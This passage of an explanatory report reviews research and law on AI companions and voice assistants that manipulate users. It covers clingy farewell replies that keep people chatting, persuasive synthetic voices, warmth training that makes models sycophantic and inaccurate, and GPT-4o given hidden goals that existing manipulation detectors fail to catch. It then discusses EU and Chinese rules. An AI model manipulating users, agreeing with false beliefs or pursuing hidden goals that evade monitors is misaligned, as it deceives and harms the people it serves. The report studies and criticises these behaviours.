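Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the only one of the six at the time that sold no premium extras. This fits the idea that incentives shape behaviour, though a single app can't establish it. The audit also doesn't show that anyone at the other companies wanted clingy chatbots. The researchers picked popular characters at random for three of the apps, and some of those may be possessive because their creators wrote them that way. Carroll and his co-authors would need to know whether the chatbots' replies changed when those replies stopped keeping users in the app.

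To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat by text for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies, after which they could leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
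| Mentions one more thing to tell her | 98 | 3.6 |
| Acts out grabbing her arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Protests that she is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Claims to exist only for her | 42 | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies made people stay longer and write more, but the effects were small in absolute terms, at most about 80 extra seconds on average. The researchers had told participants when to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave. People who did want to leave could find a single manipulative reply less persuasive or more annoying.

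Participants also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity helped explain why the hint of "one more thing" worked. Angrier participants sent more messages but didn't spend more time chatting, which fits short, irritated answers. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. These ratings are weaker evidence than the comparison between replies because participants gave them after the chat ended. But the researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing, and in three-quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving. Many users were being polite, including one who told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too".

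A system that learned from the number of messages would count the angry replies as successes. Voice might help, since an assistant that noticed the anger could learn to stop provoking it. But it would be less likely to give up the hint, which gets the most extra time out of people. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 74 for the reply that acted out physical restraint, 46 for a neutral goodbye and 43 for the hint. People considered the hint more manipulative than the neutral reply, but it didn't make them want to leave.

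The hint doesn't depend on a long relationship either. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. None of these experiments required the chatbot to infer what anyone felt.

#### Voices that sway listeners

A spoken assistant can also influence people through its own voice. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with synthetic female voices speaking Mandarin. They made the voices sound authoritative, very friendly, emotional, urgent or hesitant, and played them to 36 people who were choosing products or answers to questions. In the question task, the researchers tried to get listeners to accept false information.

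An authoritative voice raised the share of people who chose the promoted answer from 22.7 to 77.3 per cent. For products, the share rose from 2.9 to 61.7 per cent. The researchers report this as an increase of 2,027.6 per cent, which is so large mainly because almost nobody chose the product at first. A rise of 59 percentage points is still remarkable for a change in voice. But the study had few listeners, one language and only female voices, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

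Friendly and emotional voices often worked best at a moderate strength, while exaggerated urgency could provoke resistance. Listeners often didn't notice the influence, so it was hidden in the sense Susser and his co-authors mean. The effect also varied by situation, with people preferring an authoritative voice for questions and a more emotional one for shopping.

The experiment concerned the voice people heard and did not depend on detecting how they felt. An assistant that both varied its voice and inferred the user's feelings could try several voices on her and keep the one after which she sounded most willing. Zhang and colleagues found that people's preferences differ, which suggests that the assistant would have something to learn about each user.

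#### Warmth and accuracy

Softening bad news can mislead a user if the facts change along with the tone. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to write more warmly and compared them with the originals on questions with known answers. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and their mistakes included false factual claims and bad medical advice. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user's message expressed sadness.

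The users' feelings were written into the messages, not inferred from a voice, but the result still matters for voice assistants. If a model becomes less accurate when its input shows that a user is sad, better recognition of sadness could lead to worse answers for sad people. This could happen without anyone intending it or gaining from it, so on Carroll and his co-authors' account it might not be manipulation, even though the user ends up with a false belief and feels good about it.

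#### Hidden incentives

A company might try to prevent manipulation by scanning its AI's replies for manipulative language. Shen and colleagues tested whether such scans find the conversations that change people's minds. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o in writing for advice on everyday matters like money, health and loneliness. In some conversations, the model had a hidden goal that was either harmful, such as making the user more dependent on it, or meant to promote the user's well-being. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

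Existing methods for detecting manipulation did not track how far people's beliefs moved. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but some consistently overestimated it and others underestimated it. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025), in which models with a hidden harmful goal were nearly as effective without explicit psychological tactics as with them. A filter for guilt-inducing phrases might therefore catch the hurt goodbye but miss a calm, well-timed recommendation. Examining what a model is rewarded for in training would probably reveal more than searching its output for suspicious sentences.

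### Where the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules on inferring emotions and on manipulating people, so an assistant can break one set without breaking the other.

#### What counts as emotion recognition

According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data is personal data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Measurements of a voice can qualify even if nobody uses them to identify the speaker.

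Several examples on the European Commission's *Biometrics* page resemble the assistants discussed here. One is a call-centre system that estimates customers' satisfaction from vocal tone, pitch and volume. Another is a watch that monitors its owner's mood from voice and heart rate, even if only the owner receives the result. A third measures players' excitement and frustration from their faces and posture to improve a game. This is close to learning preferences from inferred feelings, although it uses a camera instead of a microphone.

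The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains what the Act counts as emotion recognition. The Act's list of emotions includes anger, sadness and satisfaction, but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Noticing that someone has raised her voice is not emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. By the same reasoning, an assistant could record a two-second pause without meeting the definition, but it would meet the definition if it treated the pause as annoyance.

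The definition requires biometric data, so it does not cover an assistant that infers frustration only from a transcript. This is a large gap, because words often reveal more than tone and a company can exploit a feeling equally well from either source. It is also unclear how the rules apply to an audio language model that was not built to recognise emotions but whose answers change with the user's tone, because the definition refers to a system's purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum notes a similar doubt about the workplace ban when inferring emotions is only a secondary function.

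Emotion recognition is legal in most settings, but the Act classifies it as high-risk, which brings requirements such as technical documentation and quality standards for training data. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category. The regulation also lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. A company could use such data to check whether its recogniser misreads people with a particular illness.

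#### Work and school

Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer that uses its staff's voice assistant to infer their moods would probably break this rule. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Commission interprets both settings broadly enough to include recruitment and admissions, and that the exceptions don't cover general monitoring of stress or burnout. The ban protects employees and students, so a call centre may still analyse its customers' voices under the high-risk rules.

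One reason for the ban is the imbalance of power, since an employee can't easily refuse. The other is that such systems, according to the Act's preamble, have limited reliability, lack specificity and generalise poorly. The evidence on unfamiliar speakers, other cultures and speakers' own reports supports these concerns. They apply just as much to a customer at home, but the ban doesn't protect that customer.

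Data-protection law can go further. In 2022 the Hungarian data-protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the EU's privacy rules by using AI to analyse emotions in customers' and employees' voices, and ordered the bank to stop.

#### Manipulative techniques

The Act also bans some manipulation, whether or not a system infers emotions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe a ban on subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and another on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. In both cases the system must distort people's behaviour, or aim to, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that each ban applies only to systems that meet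 all its conditions.

The legal line is very different from the philosophical ones because it requires harm. Carroll and his co-authors can call a harmless influence manipulative, but the Commission's guidelines expressly exclude manipulative systems from the ban if they are unlikely to cause significant harm. A hurt goodbye from an app that keeps someone for another half a minute would hardly count as significant harm. The case for applying the ban would be stronger if the goodbye were part of a pattern that made a vulnerable person dependent on the app.

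Loneliness is also missing from the listed vulnerabilities. A company that targets lonely users might break the law if they are lonely because they are old or disabled, or if its methods are deceptive and the purchases ruinous. Selling a modest subscription to a lonely 35-year-old would probably violate neither prohibition. Slowing down for a confused user and gently delivering a correct refusal are clearly lawful.

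The law avoids one of the philosophers' difficulties because it applies when a system has the effect of distorting behaviour, even without that objective. Regulators therefore don't always have to prove what a company or a model was aiming at. The word "purposefully" could still be hard to apply when training produced a manipulative technique that nobody designed. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

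The 2026 regulation left these prohibitions and the workplace ban unchanged, and added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written a year after the original bans took effect, found that no authority had announced any action to enforce them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement at national and EU level.

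#### Duties to inform users

Since the same date, companies that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, they must do so clearly and no later than the first exposure. Companies must also make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

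A notice makes the influence less hidden, but perhaps not by much. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the duty to notify users does not include stating the system's purpose. A company could meet it by announcing that the assistant analyses emotions in the user's voice, without adding that it uses them to time its offers. Privacy law still generally requires companies to explain why they process personal data, but users may find that explanation only in a long policy. And knowing that emotion recognition is running doesn't remove the guilt a user may feel about hanging up.

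#### China's rules on human-like services

China regulates the relationship between the user and the service more directly. Its Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, which came into force on 15 July 2026, cover services offered to the public in China that simulate human personality and provide sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). The measures limit how the models may behave and make providers liable for breaches (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*).

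China issued separate rules on ethical review in March 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, they require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees, and outside experts must also review certain high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health.

China's July measures cover services according to the kind of interaction they offer, whereas the EU defines emotion recognition by the data a system uses. The Chinese measures therefore address services such as a text-only companion with messages that beg users to stay, even though it uses no biometric data. A railway's voice assistant that infers callers' moods but never acts as a friend would count as high-risk in the EU but would probably fall outside the Chinese measures.
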